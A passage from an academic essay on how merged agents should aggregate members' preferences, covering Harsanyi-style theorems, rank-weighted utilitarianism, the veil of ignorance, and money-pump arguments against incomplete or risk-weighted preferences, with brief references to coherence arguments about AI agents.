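where wᵢ is the welfare of member i and each φᵢ is continuous and increasing.

An example shows why the members' contributions must be separate. Suppose that when Csaba has 0, the merged agent prefers 5 each for Afryea and Beom-seok to 11 for Afryea and 0 for Beom-seok, but when Csaba has 20, it has the opposite preference.

| Prospect | Heads (Afryea, Beom-seok, Csaba) | Tails (Afryea, Beom-seok, Csaba) |
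|---|---|---|
| g | 11, 0, 0 | 5, 5, 20 |
| h | 5, 5, 0 | 11, 0, 20 |

By dominance, the merged agent must prefer h to g, because it finds h's outcome better whether the coin lands heads or tails. But each person has the same even chances under g and h, so the merged agent must also be indifferent between them. It can avoid this contradiction only if its ranking of some members' levels doesn't depend on the levels of the rest, and this independence leads to the sum.

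Moving welfare between states shows why the merged agent must take an expected value. Suppose the sum is 7 on heads and 3 on tails, with each φᵢ set to 0 at a welfare of 0. By compensation and dominance, we can assume that Afryea alone accounts for the 7 and Beom-seok alone for the 3. Moving Beom-seok's 3 from tails to heads doesn't change anyone's chances, so the merged agent is indifferent to the move. The sums are now 10 and 0. Only their total across the states can matter, which rules out a risk function. An egalitarian may object to the move, since it changes how evenly people fare. In a second theorem, for populations that can vary, Gustafsson and colleagues apply their condition only to people who are sure to exist, and no longer need to assume compensation.

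Every member with a strictly increasing risk function respects stochastic dominance, so these premises allow members who weight risks by rank. But the merged agent must evaluate each member's risks by expected utility, and it will overrule any member who makes the typical choices in the Allais paradox.

Defenders of risk weighting can reject either of two premises. Those who apply a risk function to the total must reject the condition on stochastic dominance, and they give up more than the coin-flip case suggests. Suppose one option gives both Afryea and Beom-seok 6 on heads and 1 on tails. Another gives Afryea 5 and Beom-seok 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. The first is better for each of them whatever their attitude to risk, since it offers an even chance of 6 or 1 instead of 5 or 0. But with r(p) = p², the first option's total of 12 or 2 has a risk-weighted value of 2 + 0.25 × 10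 = 4.5. The second option's total is a sure 5, so the merged agent picks the second.

Those who add up the members' risk-weighted values can accept that condition but must reject statewise dominance. This seems to me the better choice for agents who merge by agreement, because the merged agent never overrides a preference they all share. However, it has to stick to the sure 5s even when it learns how the coin landed and would rather have the 11.

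## Equal treatment in place of unanimous consent

Adding up the members' risk-weighted values violates dominance, and applying a risk function to their total violates the Pareto principle. A designer could start instead from the idea that the merged agent should treat its members alike. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) proved that if all the members share one ranking of gambles, a version of this idea fully determines the merged agent's preferences. The result holds for any shared ranking, including one that has gaps, violates independence, or treats some goods as infinitely more valuable than others.

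### A ranking that everyone shares

A member's prospect under a lottery is the list of probabilities that the lottery gives to that member's possible levels of welfare. The theorem assumes a single ranking of prospects, which places P at least as high as Q exactly when P is at least as good for any one member as Q is for any other. The theorem requires only that this ranking be transitive and place every prospect at least as high as itself.

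Harsanyi's weighted-sum theorem leaves the weights open because it doesn't compare members in this way. His argument for an unweighted sum does, and McCarthy and colleagues point out that a shared ranking is already implicit in it. They mention several possible sources for this ranking, such as objective facts about how well lives go, a single planner's judgments, or a consensus that pools people's preferences. Harsanyi counted a person's tastes as part of the situation we evaluate, and argued that fully rational people would agree on how good it is to be Ann with her tastes and circumstances or Bob with his. Other philosophers have heavily criticized that argument, but the weighted-sum theorem doesn't rely on it.

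The assumption is strong for agents with different goals. If agent 1 wants x and agent 2 wants y, each can rank every lottery over x, y and z without any view on whether x for agent 1 is better than y for agent 2. The shared ranking must normally settle that comparison. It may also have to rank a 50–50 lottery between being agent 1 with x and being agent 2 with z, which neither agent's own preferences cover.

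Given a shared ranking, the theorem has three axioms:

- Anteriority: if every member faces the same prospect under one lottery as under another, the merged agent is indifferent between the lotteries.
- Reduction to Prospects: if two lotteries each guarantee that all members end up at the same level, the merged agent ranks them as the shared ranking ranks the prospect they give each member.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: if a lottery is a mixture of two others, exchanging the members' places within one of the two makes no difference.

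Anteriority is much weaker than Pareto indifference, which also applies when members are indifferent between two different prospects. Two-Stage Anonymity follows from ordinary anonymity plus independence, but McCarthy and colleagues prefer a defence that doesn't use independence. They hold that two lotteries are equally good if every pattern of welfare, ignoring who occupies which position, has the same probability under both.

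For any shared ranking, exactly one ranking of lotteries satisfies the three axioms. Write Pᵢ(L) for member i's prospect under lottery L, and average the prospects of all n members:

p(L) = (P₁(L) + … + Pₙ(L)) / n.

The merged agent finds L at least as good as L′ exactly when p(L) is at least as high as p(L′) in the shared ranking. Here p(L) is the averaged prospect, which is what someone would face if they had an equal chance of being each member.

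### The proof in three steps

Suppose L gives Ann 4 and Bob 0 for certain.

1. L is the same as an even mixture of L with itself. Exchange Ann and Bob in one half of the mixture, and a coin flip now decides which of them gets 4. By Two-Stage Anonymity, the merged agent is indifferent between this flip and L.
2. Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 4 or 0. They would have the same chances if the coin decided whether both get 4 or both get 0, so by Anteriority the merged agent is indifferent between the two flips.
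3. The last flip guarantees that Ann and Bob end up level. By Reduction to Prospects, the merged agent ranks it against other such lotteries as the shared ranking ranks an even chance of 4 or 0.

We can convert any lottery in this way. With more members, the first step mixes all rearrangements of the members in equal proportions. Conversely, the averaging rule satisfies the axioms because p(L) depends only on the members' prospects, equals P when everybody faces P, and stays the same when members trade places in part of a mixture.

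Many egalitarians will object to one of the first two steps. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that flipping a coin for a prize is fairer than giving it to Ann, which conflicts with step 1. Someone might also prefer the flip that leaves Ann and Bob equally well off to the flip that leaves one better off than the other, which conflicts with step 2. McCarthy and colleagues treat indifference to both kinds of equality as a mark of utilitarianism, and call every merged ranking that fits the theorem "quasi utilitarian".

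### From a shared ranking to a sum

If the shared ranking is based on expected utility, the expected utility of p(L) is the average of the members' expected utilities. The merged agent therefore maximizes the expected sum of their utilities, weighted equally. This is Harsanyi's utilitarian conclusion, reached without assuming that the merged agent maximizes expected utility or obeys the full Pareto principle.

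Suppose instead that the shared ranking is incomplete and a set of utility functions represents it. The merged agent then has a set of expected sums, as in the theorem of Danan and colleagues, but each sum applies the same utility function to everybody. This resolves the case of the twins, a philosopher and an artist, who swap careers and lose their asthma. Their total utility is higher after the change by either standard for comparing careers, so the merged agent prefers the change, even though each twin's prospects with and without it are incomparable.

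Rank-dependent preferences produce a rank-weighted sum. If the members' utilities run from the lowest, w₁, to the highest, wₙ, the merged agent gives wₖ the weight

r((n − k + 1)/n) − r((n − k)/n).

With r(p) = p² and four members, the weights from worst-off to best-off are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16. McCarthy and colleagues compare these outcomes:

| Utilities of the four members | Rank-weighted sum |
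|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16/16 |
| 5, 0, 1, 1 | (0 + 5 + 3 + 5)/16 = 13/16 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | (3 + 1)/16 = 4/16 |
| 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5/16 |

When the last two members have 1 each, the merged agent prefers giving the first two 1 each to giving one of them 5 and the other 0. When the last two have 0 each, it prefers the 5 and 0 split. This is Allais's pattern, with people in place of lottery tickets. An egalitarian may find it natural, since choosing the split gives up perfect equality in the first comparison but only replaces one unequal distribution with another in the second.

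A more extreme risk function, which gives no weight to anything short of certainty, makes the merged agent consider only the worst-off member. But risk functions don't have to be pessimistic. According to McCarthy and colleagues, those with the best empirical support are S-shaped. In a large enough group, S-shaped functions favour some transfers from well-off members to members who are even better off. This is a reason to doubt that people's attitudes to inequality simply match their attitudes to risk.

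When outcomes are certain and the group is fixed, the axioms allow any transitive ranking that ignores who gets what, given a suitable shared ranking of prospects. They become restrictive when the merged agent has to rank gambles.

### Overriding the members

Suppose Ann and Bob both have r(p) = p². Ann can have 1 for certain or flip a coin for 5 or 0, and Bob has 1 whatever she does. The flip is worth 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 to Ann, so she prefers it, and Bob is indifferent. But the merged agent evaluates an equal chance of being Ann or Bob. If Ann flips the coin, the merged agent faces a 1/4 chance of 0, a 1/2 chance of 1 and a 1/4 chance of 5. This is worth 13/16, which is less than a certain 1, so the merged agent refuses the flip. It would still refuse if the flip also raised Bob's utility to 1.1, although both Ann and Bob would then strictly prefer it.

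If Bob had 0 instead of 1, the merged agent would accept the flip, valuing it at 5/16 and declining at 4/16. Its decision about Ann's gamble depends on how Bob is doing, even though the gamble doesn't affect him.

We can see how general the problem is by letting a share α of the members face either P or P′ while everybody else faces Q. The merged agent compares

αP + (1 − α)Q with αP′ + (1 − α)Q.

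The Pareto principle requires it to rank these mixtures as the affected members rank P and P′. Independence places the same requirement on the shared ranking. Because α is always a fraction in finite groups, applying the Pareto principle to groups of every size establishes independence only for mixtures in fractional proportions. McCarthy and colleagues think no plausible theory accepts independence for those mixtures and rejects it for the rest.

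The version of the principle they use, Full Pareto, also applies when some members can't rank their prospects under two lotteries. If all the other members are indifferent, the merged agent must not rank the lotteries either. This holds only when, under each lottery, the undecided members all have equally good prospects. Without that restriction, the merged agent could not be indifferent when the philosopher and the artist merely trade places.

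Full Pareto implies both Anteriority and Reduction to Prospects. Together with Two-Stage Anonymity, it therefore yields an expected sum without assuming independence (though the utilities may be vectors, as explained below). Anyone who thinks it rational to violate independence must give up either Full Pareto or Two-Stage Anonymity. McCarthy and colleagues give up Full Pareto here, but leave open the option of giving up Two-Stage Anonymity instead. Agents who merge by agreement may have no reason to want anonymity, so for them the second option looks more attractive.

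The theorem also extends to unknown probabilities, where the merged agent can again override a preference that all the members share. Suppose the two maxmin agents who both preferred a lottery to the act that gives x in s and y in t have comparable utilities. Under the act, someone with an equal chance of being either agent has a known even chance of getting their favourite outcome, whichever state is actual. The merged agent therefore sees no ambiguity in the act and picks it, which agrees with the sum of the members' utilities but goes against both members' preference for the lottery.

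### Dominance can fail too

Giving up the Pareto principle would be easier to accept if it secured dominance, but it doesn't. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, gives a general construction, which we can apply to the four-person case:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| Second | 5, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |

The merged agent with r(p) = p² prefers the first gamble's outcome to the second's whether the coin lands heads (16/16 to 13/16) or tails (5/16 to 4/16). Yet every member has the same chances under both gambles, so Anteriority requires the merged agent to be indifferent between them. If we take a tiny amount from everybody under the first gamble, its outcome is still better either way, but the merged agent now prefers the second gamble.

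McCarthy and colleagues give a two-person example with r(p) = p². The merged agent finds −1 for one person and 3 for the other exactly as good as 0 for both, because the rank-weighted sum is 0. The same is true of −2 and 6. But a coin flip between these two outcomes is worth −0.25, so the merged agent would rather give both people −0.125 for certain, even though that is worse than either result of the flip.

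Suppose the shared ranking is complete and suitably continuous, and the merged agent respects stochastic dominance in groups of every finite size. Dominance now applies to the value of whole outcomes instead of one member's welfare. McCarthy and colleagues prove that the shared ranking must then follow expected utility, and that the merged agent must maximize the expected sum.

### The veil of ignorance

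In 1953, two years before his weighted-sum theorem, Harsanyi proposed judging a society by how a self-interested person would rank it without knowing which member they would be. John Rawls later named this the veil of ignorance. Critics have asked why a self-interested choice made in ignorance should have any bearing on morality. The averaged prospect p(L) is exactly what a person behind the veil would face. Because McCarthy and colleagues don't start from the veil, their axioms provide an independent argument for using it.

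Harsanyi believed that if the population could vary, choosing behind the veil would lead to maximizing average welfare instead of total welfare. The theorem for variable populations is compatible with both. It treats never existing as a possible result for each person. Its one condition on the shared ranking is that adding the same chance of never existing to two prospects doesn't change their order. How that ranking places nonexistence determines whether the merged agent favours totals, averages or something else.

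In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) uses the veil to argue that worse-off people should count for more. One of her examples compares a policy that gives everyone a utility of 4 with one that leaves 20% of people at 1, 50% at 4, 29% at 6 and 1% at 7. Someone behind the veil who maximizes expected utility chooses the unequal policy, which is worth 4.01. Someone with the risk function r(p) = p² values it at 3.10 and chooses the equal policy. Rawls thought that people behind the veil couldn't assign probabilities and should look only at the worst position, which is worth 1 under the unequal policy.

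Reasonable people have different risk functions, so Buchak must say which one to use. She imagines an acquaintance with a sore shoulder, equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would do nothing for a spasm and help a pulled muscle a little. A patient could reasonably choose either treatment. Buchak thinks that if we don't know the patient's attitude to risk, we should choose ice, even if we would take the gamble ourselves. By contrast, no flavour is the default when we buy ice cream for someone whose tastes we don't know. She concludes that when we choose for others without knowing their attitude to risk, we should adopt the most cautious reasonable one. If everybody behind the veil does this, they agree on the same rank-weighted sum.

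The exception for known attitudes matters when agents merge, because they may know one another's attitudes to risk. If we knew a single patient's attitude, Buchak's principle would require us to defer to it. But behind the veil she sets actual attitudes aside, along with everything else that distinguishes one person from another. A daring agent that can refuse to merge has no obvious reason to accept having its attitude set aside.

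Buchak considers only policies whose results are certain. Nebel asks how her view should handle gambles. His example has two people, here called Ann and Bob, two equally likely states, and r(p) = p² throughout. Each pair of utilities lists Ann's first.

| Option | In s | In t | Rank-weighted sums in s and t | Values to Ann and Bob | Value behind the veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 32, 32 | 56, 24 | 32, 32 | 38, 26 | 30 |
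| H | 32, 28 | 60, 32 | 29, 39 | 39, 29 | 32 |
| J | 24, 32 | 56, 32 | 26, 38 | 32, 32 | 30 |
| K | 52, 24 | 24, 52 | 31, 31 | 31, 31 | 31 |

Evaluating states first means applying the risk function to the two rank-weighted sums, which gives G 32 and H 31.5. This method selects G, although Ann and Bob would both prefer H whatever their attitudes to risk. Evaluating members first means taking the rank-weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's values, which gives H 31.5 and J 32. This method selects J, although H has the better outcome in both states. Nebel adds that an agent using this second method would refuse free information about which state is actual, because it knows it would choose H after learning the answer.

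The person choosing behind the veil does not know who they are or which state is actual, and Nebel sees no reason to consider either question before the other. They have a 1/4 chance each of being Ann in s, Ann in t, Bob in s and Bob in t. This method correctly ranks H above G and J. But it also ranks K above G, even though G's outcome is better in both states, and K above J, even though both people prefer J. G and J look identical from behind the veil because each offers equal chances of 24, 32, 32 and 56. The person choosing cannot tell which numbers occur in the same state or belong to the same person, and both principles depend on this information.

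Buchak could reply that her argument covers only sure outcomes, so a designer may use the veil to compare outcomes and some other method to compare gambles. But she would have to explain why the veil is a guide to comparing outcomes and not gambles. She could also reject the Pareto principle, as many egalitarians do. Nebel thinks this reply fits badly with Buchak's claim that a choice should be justifiable to each person, since neither Ann nor Bob would accept K over J. That seems right. Someone who relies on the three axioms instead of on justifiability is more consistent, but still has to accept K.

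### Sums of vectors

So far the utilities have been ordinary numbers, which requires continuity. McCarthy and colleagues show that if the shared ranking satisfies independence, even without continuity, it can be represented with vectors instead. We can still add vectors and average them by probability, so the merged agent still ranks lotteries by an expected sum. A set of utility functions is the special case in which each function gives one entry of the vector, and one vector ranks at least as high as another only if it is at least as high in every entry.

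In other cases the entries have an order of importance. Suppose each person cares about love first and uses money only to break ties, so that their utility is the pair (love, money). The merged agent adds up the pairs and compares total expected love first, using money only to break ties. It will let any number of people lose any amount of money to give one person a one-in-a-million chance of slightly more love. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to keep continuity, although the merged agent is only following a priority that all the members share.

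Even a rule that doesn't seem to involve addition can take this form. Suppose everyone ranks prospects by the lowest welfare level at which their probabilities differ, and prefers the prospect with the smaller chance of that level. The merged agent then gives priority to the worst-off person, and considers the next worst-off only to break a tie. To write this rule as a sum, we give each person a vector with −1 in the entry for their welfare level and 0 elsewhere. Each entry of the sum is then minus the number of people at that level, and the merged agent compares these entries starting from the lowest level.

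An earlier theorem by McCarthy and colleagues drops the shared ranking and anonymity but keeps the Pareto principle, and it applies even to infinite populations. Each member has its own vector-valued utility and its own preferences, which may be incomplete and may violate continuity. If everyone satisfies independence, the merged agent obeys Pareto indifference exactly when a linear transformation of the members' utilities represents its preferences. Stronger Pareto conditions require the transformation to be positive in corresponding senses. When the population is finite and all the conditions hold, the merged agent's utility is a sum of functions that each represent one member.

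A sum of this kind can still give one agent absolute priority over another. The merged agent could rank lotteries by agent 1's expected utility and use agent 2's only to break ties, so that no gain for agent 2 could outweigh even the smallest loss for agent 1. Its utility is the sum (u₁, 0) + (0, u₂), and it satisfies strong Pareto, since it prefers any change that helps one agent without hurting the other. When utilities are real numbers, strong Pareto rules out absolute priority by giving every agent a positive weight, but it doesn't rule it out without continuity.

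Infinite populations are also why anonymity must be dropped. Suppose infinitely many people stand in a line with utilities alternating between 1 and 0, and we raise one person from 0 to 1. There are still infinitely many people at each level, so rearranging the original line would produce the same pattern. Full anonymity therefore implies that the two outcomes are equally good, but strong Pareto implies that the second is better.

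The linear transformation need not be a sum in this setting. Consider options under which the members' utilities approach a limit as we move along the line. A merged agent could compare these limits first and, when they tie, compare a weighted sum that gives the first member a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. This agent prefers any change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, so it satisfies strong Pareto. But the limit is not a weighted sum of the members' utilities, because changing the utilities of any finite number of members does not affect it.

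## Whether agents are pressed into obeying the axioms

So far we have taken the agents' preferences as given. The results would matter less if agents that violate the axioms had to start obeying them or lose out, because any group would then eventually consist of expected-utility maximizers. Writers on AI have long made arguments like this. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the usual example of an agent with circular preferences that pays to trade around the circle, and suggests that competition may therefore select for agents that look like maximizers, even if nobody designed them that way.

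Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, complains that people who argue that agents must obey the axioms to avoid losses often cite theorems that don't support this claim. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are about which preferences an expected-utility formula can represent, and have nothing to do with losses. The complete class theorem does concern losses, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. That leaves money-pump arguments, in which an agent who knows every offer in advance still ends up paying for something it could have kept for free. These aren't theorems, because they need premises about how agents choose over time.

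*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the most careful set of these arguments, with one for each of the four axioms. Gustafsson wants to show that violating the axioms is irrational. The argument about AI has to show instead that capable agents will stop violating them, and a premise can be good enough for one purpose but not the other.

### Circles and tiny chances

In Gustafsson's opening story, a new professor prefers an assistant post at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, an associate post at $5,500 to the assistant post, and the full professorship to the associate post. She starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 each time she swaps to a post she prefers. After three swaps, she has her original contract back and is $60 poorer.

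She could foresee this and refuse, but she can still lose money in another sequence of offers even if she looks ahead. The dean asks for $20 to leave her contract alone. If she refuses, he will offer the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. She knows she would accept the assistant post at the last step, so at the step before she would take the associate post, which she likes better. Refusing to pay therefore gets her the associate post, and she would rather have the full professorship minus $20. So she pays, although she could have kept the full professorship for free by refusing all three times.

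Violating continuity is less dangerous. Someone who puts avoiding death above all else will pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however small the risk. Gustafsson regards this as almost exploitation and admits that the principle it violates may be less plausible than the one behind ordinary money pumps. Each payment does buy a slightly smaller chance of dying.

### A pump for incomplete preferences

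The woman choosing between law (A), law with a higher salary (A+) and philosophy (B) can swap A+ for B and then B for A. To get from there to the conclusion that she should have complete preferences, we need several premises:

- She prefers A+ to A and can't rank either of them against B.
- She knows in advance which swaps she will be able to make.
- She may choose either of two unranked options.
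- Only the options still open to her bear on what she may choose.
- Ending up with A when she could have kept A+ is a failure, and there must be a fault in one of her choices or in her preferences that explains it.

Gustafsson concedes that this pump is weak. The agent's preferences permit both swaps but require neither, so she may well stop at B, and then the exploiter has only traded one thing for another. He also thinks a cautious agent would refuse the first swap, since it might lead to something worse than A+ and can't lead to anything better. So he builds a longer pump for cautious agents. In our version, the agent starts with a law career that pays a $2,000 bonus, and bonuses of this size don't affect how law compares with philosophy.

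| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law, $1,000 bonus | Gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Law, no bonus | Gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Philosophy, $1,000 bonus | Gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Philosophy, no bonus | Keeps law, $2,000 bonus |

We can work backwards from offer 4, where she can't rank the two careers and so may choose either. Refusing offer 3 could therefore leave her in philosophy with no bonus, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to philosophy with $1,000, so she would accept it. At offer 2 she would then be choosing between law with no bonus and philosophy with $1,000, and again she may choose either. Refusing offer 1 could therefore leave her in law with no bonus, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to law with $1,000. So she accepts offer 1 and loses $1,000 that she could have saved by refusing all four offers.

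### Remembering what you turned down

Thornley replies that an agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option if it has already turned down one it prefers. Under this policy, the woman refuses A after giving up A+ for B.

The policy also protects her from the longer money pump. At offer 4 she has already declined philosophy with a bonus, so she won't take it without one. She also won't take law with nothing after declining law with $1,000. Refusing offer 1 now leads either to law with $2,000, which is better than law with $1,000, or to philosophy with $1,000, which is not worse. The cautious choice is therefore to refuse.

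The agent can follow the policy without ever acting against her preferences. Suppose she declines X and moves on to a choice between Y and Z. She foresaw this choice, so she wouldn't have moved on if both were worse than X. If Y is worse than X and Z isn't, the policy requires her to choose Z. She can't prefer Y to Z, because X would then be better than Z by transitivity.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this into a general rule for choosing between plans. At each step, the agent excludes any still-acceptable plan that was worse at an earlier step than another still-acceptable plan. He proves that an agent following the rule avoids both the sure losses its preferences would force on it and those they would merely permit. The result extends to uncertain outcomes and requires only that no preference cycle contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition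 than transitivity. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can be dynamically rational, using the example of a choice between a scuba holiday and a safari.

Critics object to letting an agent's past choices restrict its present ones. Suppose two women both hold B and can swap it for A. The first gave up A+ to get B, and the second never had A+. They have the same preferences and the same options, yet Thornley's policy lets only the second swap. Gustafsson considers the lost A+ a sunk cost. If the first woman doesn't prefer keeping her plan to abandoning it, he can't see what would be irrational about abandoning it.

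That may be a good objection to the policy as a standard of rationality, but it is much weaker evidence that capable agents won't follow it. An agent that follows the policy loses nothing by its own preferences, and it only needs to remember the options it has declined and have some foresight about coming ones.

Recent work has mostly been about how to handle gaps in preferences rather than how to remove them. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that in cases like Hare's sugar puzzle an agent must prefer the gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes agents that researchers deliberately trained to have gaps, so training can produce such gaps, at least in small simulated worlds.

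### The agent as a committee

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, suggests another way for an agent with incomplete preferences to avoid exploitation: it can keep what it has unless a change is an improvement. He models such an agent as a committee whose members each hold a veto. In his example, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza and the other wants mushrooms. They will agree to add either topping to a plain cheese pizza, but they won't agree to swap one topping for the other.

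A committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The smallest committee that works has as many members as the preferences have dimensions. Such committees resemble the sets of utility functions from earlier, but they deal only with sure outcomes, and Wentworth leaves uncertainty as an open problem. His main example is a financial market, which nobody can exploit even though it has no utility function. The traders will never spontaneously redistribute their wealth among themselves, so the market has no preference between two distributions of wealth.

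A committee whose members have utility functions u and v refuses to swap A+ for B, so the simple money pump never starts. But suppose the committee holds A and can swap it for B, then swap B for A+. The member with utility function u vetoes the first swap, so the committee keeps A even though both members prefer A+.

### A contract between the members

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, retract the earlier conclusion because of missed gains like this one. The members could sign a contract about their vetoes, and the committee would then act on a more complete preference. The paper's example has two people sharing a pizza.

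| Topping | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

To calculate the gain, suppose they get a mushroom or an anchovy pizza with equal probability. They can then make at most one change, from mushroom to anchovy or from anchovy to pepperoni. If both use their vetoes, David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5. If both waive them, they get anchovy or pepperoni with equal probability, which raises David's expected utility to 2.5 and John's to 2.

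The bargain is harder if anchovy is three times as likely as mushroom at the start, because David would have to give way more often than John. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by using a random number to determine whether David waives his veto.

| Arrangement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
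| Both waive them | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| John waives; David waives with probability 1/3 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 2.75 | 1.5 |

In the last row, anchovy is as likely as it is with vetoes, and pepperoni replaces mushroom at the same probability, so David and John both gain. Any probability between 1/6 and 2/3 for David's waiver leaves both better off, and they have to bargain over which to use. The result is a weighted-sum merger. With a weight of 2/3 on David's utility and 1/3 on John's, anchovy and pepperoni tie at 7/3, ahead of mushroom at 4/3, and the random number only breaks the tie.

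The contract depends on several assumptions, most of which Wentworth and Lorell discuss themselves.

- The members agree about which offers to expect. If David thinks anchovy is three times as likely as mushroom and John thinks the reverse, no pair of waiver probabilities suits both. They might add side bets, but then we are back to weights that favour the better predictor.
- They can bind themselves, and bargaining doesn't break down.
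- They are short-sighted when they trade, since they veto any immediate loss, but far-sighted when they sign the contract. This combination is odd in a single agent, though it makes sense if a designer or natural selection shapes a short-sighted one.
- Each member has one utility function and judges a random contract by its expected utility. Members who have gaps of their own or weight risks by rank might turn down the randomization.

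The gain also may not depend on completeness. In the equal-chances case, a committee that compares whole policies instead of single changes will notice that always changing is better for both members than never changing. It can choose that policy without forming a preference between mushroom and anchovy. An agent that can't foresee the later offers would miss the gain, but it also wouldn't know that it had a reason to change its preferences.

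Still, the contract argument is partly right. By the same reasoning as in Critch and Russell's proof, if an agent can randomize between policies, any policy that no other policy beats maximizes some weighted sum of its utility functions. So within one decision problem, an agent that plans well but has gaps in its preferences is hard to tell apart from an agent without them. A commenter on Petersen's post similarly objects that his rule makes preferences complete all at once, at the start, rather than preventing them from becoming complete.

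Petersen responds with the example of a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off towards the water. He also proves limits on how far an agent's choices can complete its preferences when it meets options it had never thought of. I think both sides have a point. If an agent plans its whole life as one problem, its behaviour may fit a single set of weights from then on, but its preferences didn't determine those weights, and a different plan would have produced different ones.

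### Changing your mind halfway through a gamble

Thornley suspects that without completeness the other axioms lose their support too, because Gustafsson's arguments for them rely on it. He is right about the full-strength axioms, but Gustafsson's money pumps against circular preferences and against Allais's choices work without completeness, so an agent with incomplete preferences is still vulnerable to them.

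The risk-weighting agent with r(p) = p² and square-root utility preferred Allais's gamble B, a sure $1 million, to gamble A. We can offer it the two gambles as a decision tree:

- If the draw is one of tickets 1–89, the agent gets $1 million.
- If it is one of tickets 90–100, the agent learns this and chooses between:
  - $1 million for sure
  - a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing

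Before the draw, the agent values planning to take the sure million at 1 and planning to gamble at 0.992, so it plans to take the million. If it then learns that the ticket is one of the last eleven and evaluates the gamble afresh, it values the gamble at (10/11)² × 2.236 ≈ 1.85, so it now wants to gamble.

The reversal doesn't depend on these numbers. If tickets 1–89 pay nothing, a tree of the same shape offers Allais's gambles C and D. The choice after the draw is identical in both trees, but someone with the typical preferences plans to take the safe option in one and the gamble in the other. Whichever option they prefer when they reach that choice, they will want to abandon one of the plans.

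The outcome depends on how the agent handles its future choices. A naive agent picks the best plan and ignores the chance that it will change its mind. If it holds gamble A, it will pay a fee worth 0.005 units of utility to exchange it for B before the draw, because 0.995 is more than 0.992. When it learns that the ticket is one of the last eleven, it willingly swaps back. It has then lost 0.005 on every ticket.

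A sophisticated agent predicts its own choices and refuses that exchange. But in the original tree, it knows it will gamble if it gets the chance, so it will pay 0.005 to remove the choice and guarantee the million. It too ends up worse off on every ticket than if it had kept the choice and taken the million.

Edward McClennen's resolute agent, described in 1990, pays nothing because it adopts the plan of taking the million and carries it out. The economist Mark Machina had defended a related view in 1989, arguing that an agent that violates independence shouldn't judge the rest of the decision tree afresh, because the risks it has already run still bear on what it wants. For such an agent, a million after narrowly missing a guaranteed million isn't the same prospect as a million offered without that near miss.

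Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. If the agent sticks to the plan while preferring, all things considered, to drop it, he thinks it chooses irrationally. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it escapes the money pump only by giving up the preferences it was meant to defend. And if it cares about sticking to the plan for its own sake, he asks why it should, once the reasons for adopting the plan no longer apply.

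These objections are stronger here than they were for gaps. The woman with unranked careers never has to choose an option she likes less, but the Allais agent has to turn down a gamble that it values at nearly twice the sure million when it evaluates the gamble afresh. Machina's version avoids that conflict only by making the agent's current preferences depend on gambles that are already over.

### Ambiguity and new information

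Ambiguity-averse agents face the same problem when they learn something. With Ellsberg's urn, our maxmin agent values a bet on "black or yellow" at 2/3 and one on "red or yellow" at 1/3. Suppose the agent wins if the ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent learns this and then chooses whether to bet on red or on black. Its best plan is to bet on black.

Now the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates each of its priors in the usual way, the probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3 and that of red from 1/3 to 1. It values each bet by its worst case, which is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so it switches to red. A sophisticated agent would pay up to 1/3, half the value of its best plan, to have the bet on black fixed in advance, while a resolute agent would bet on black without having to pay for this.

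The agent could also enlarge its set of priors by combining every probability it allows for yellow with every probability it allows for black given that the ball isn't yellow. Its later choice then matches its plan, but the new set includes priors on which the probability of red isn't 1/3, although the agent knows that 30 of the 90 balls are red. The agent also now values "black or yellow" at 0 and "red or yellow" at 1/3, so it no longer makes the Ellsberg choices.

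Gustafsson's pump for these choices uses a coin toss. On heads the agent holds a bet on black, and on tails a bet on "red or yellow". After the toss it would pay 0.1 to exchange black for red, or "red or yellow" for "black or yellow". Whatever colour the ball is, the agent wins on exactly one side of the coin, with or without the exchanges, so it would be paying 0.1 for the same even chance of winning. If it foresees this, it will pay 0.05 at the start to prevent the offers, when it could have refused them for free. The same method works on Allais's choices, because an even chance of A or D gives the same probabilities of each prize as an even chance of B or C.

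### What the pressure favours

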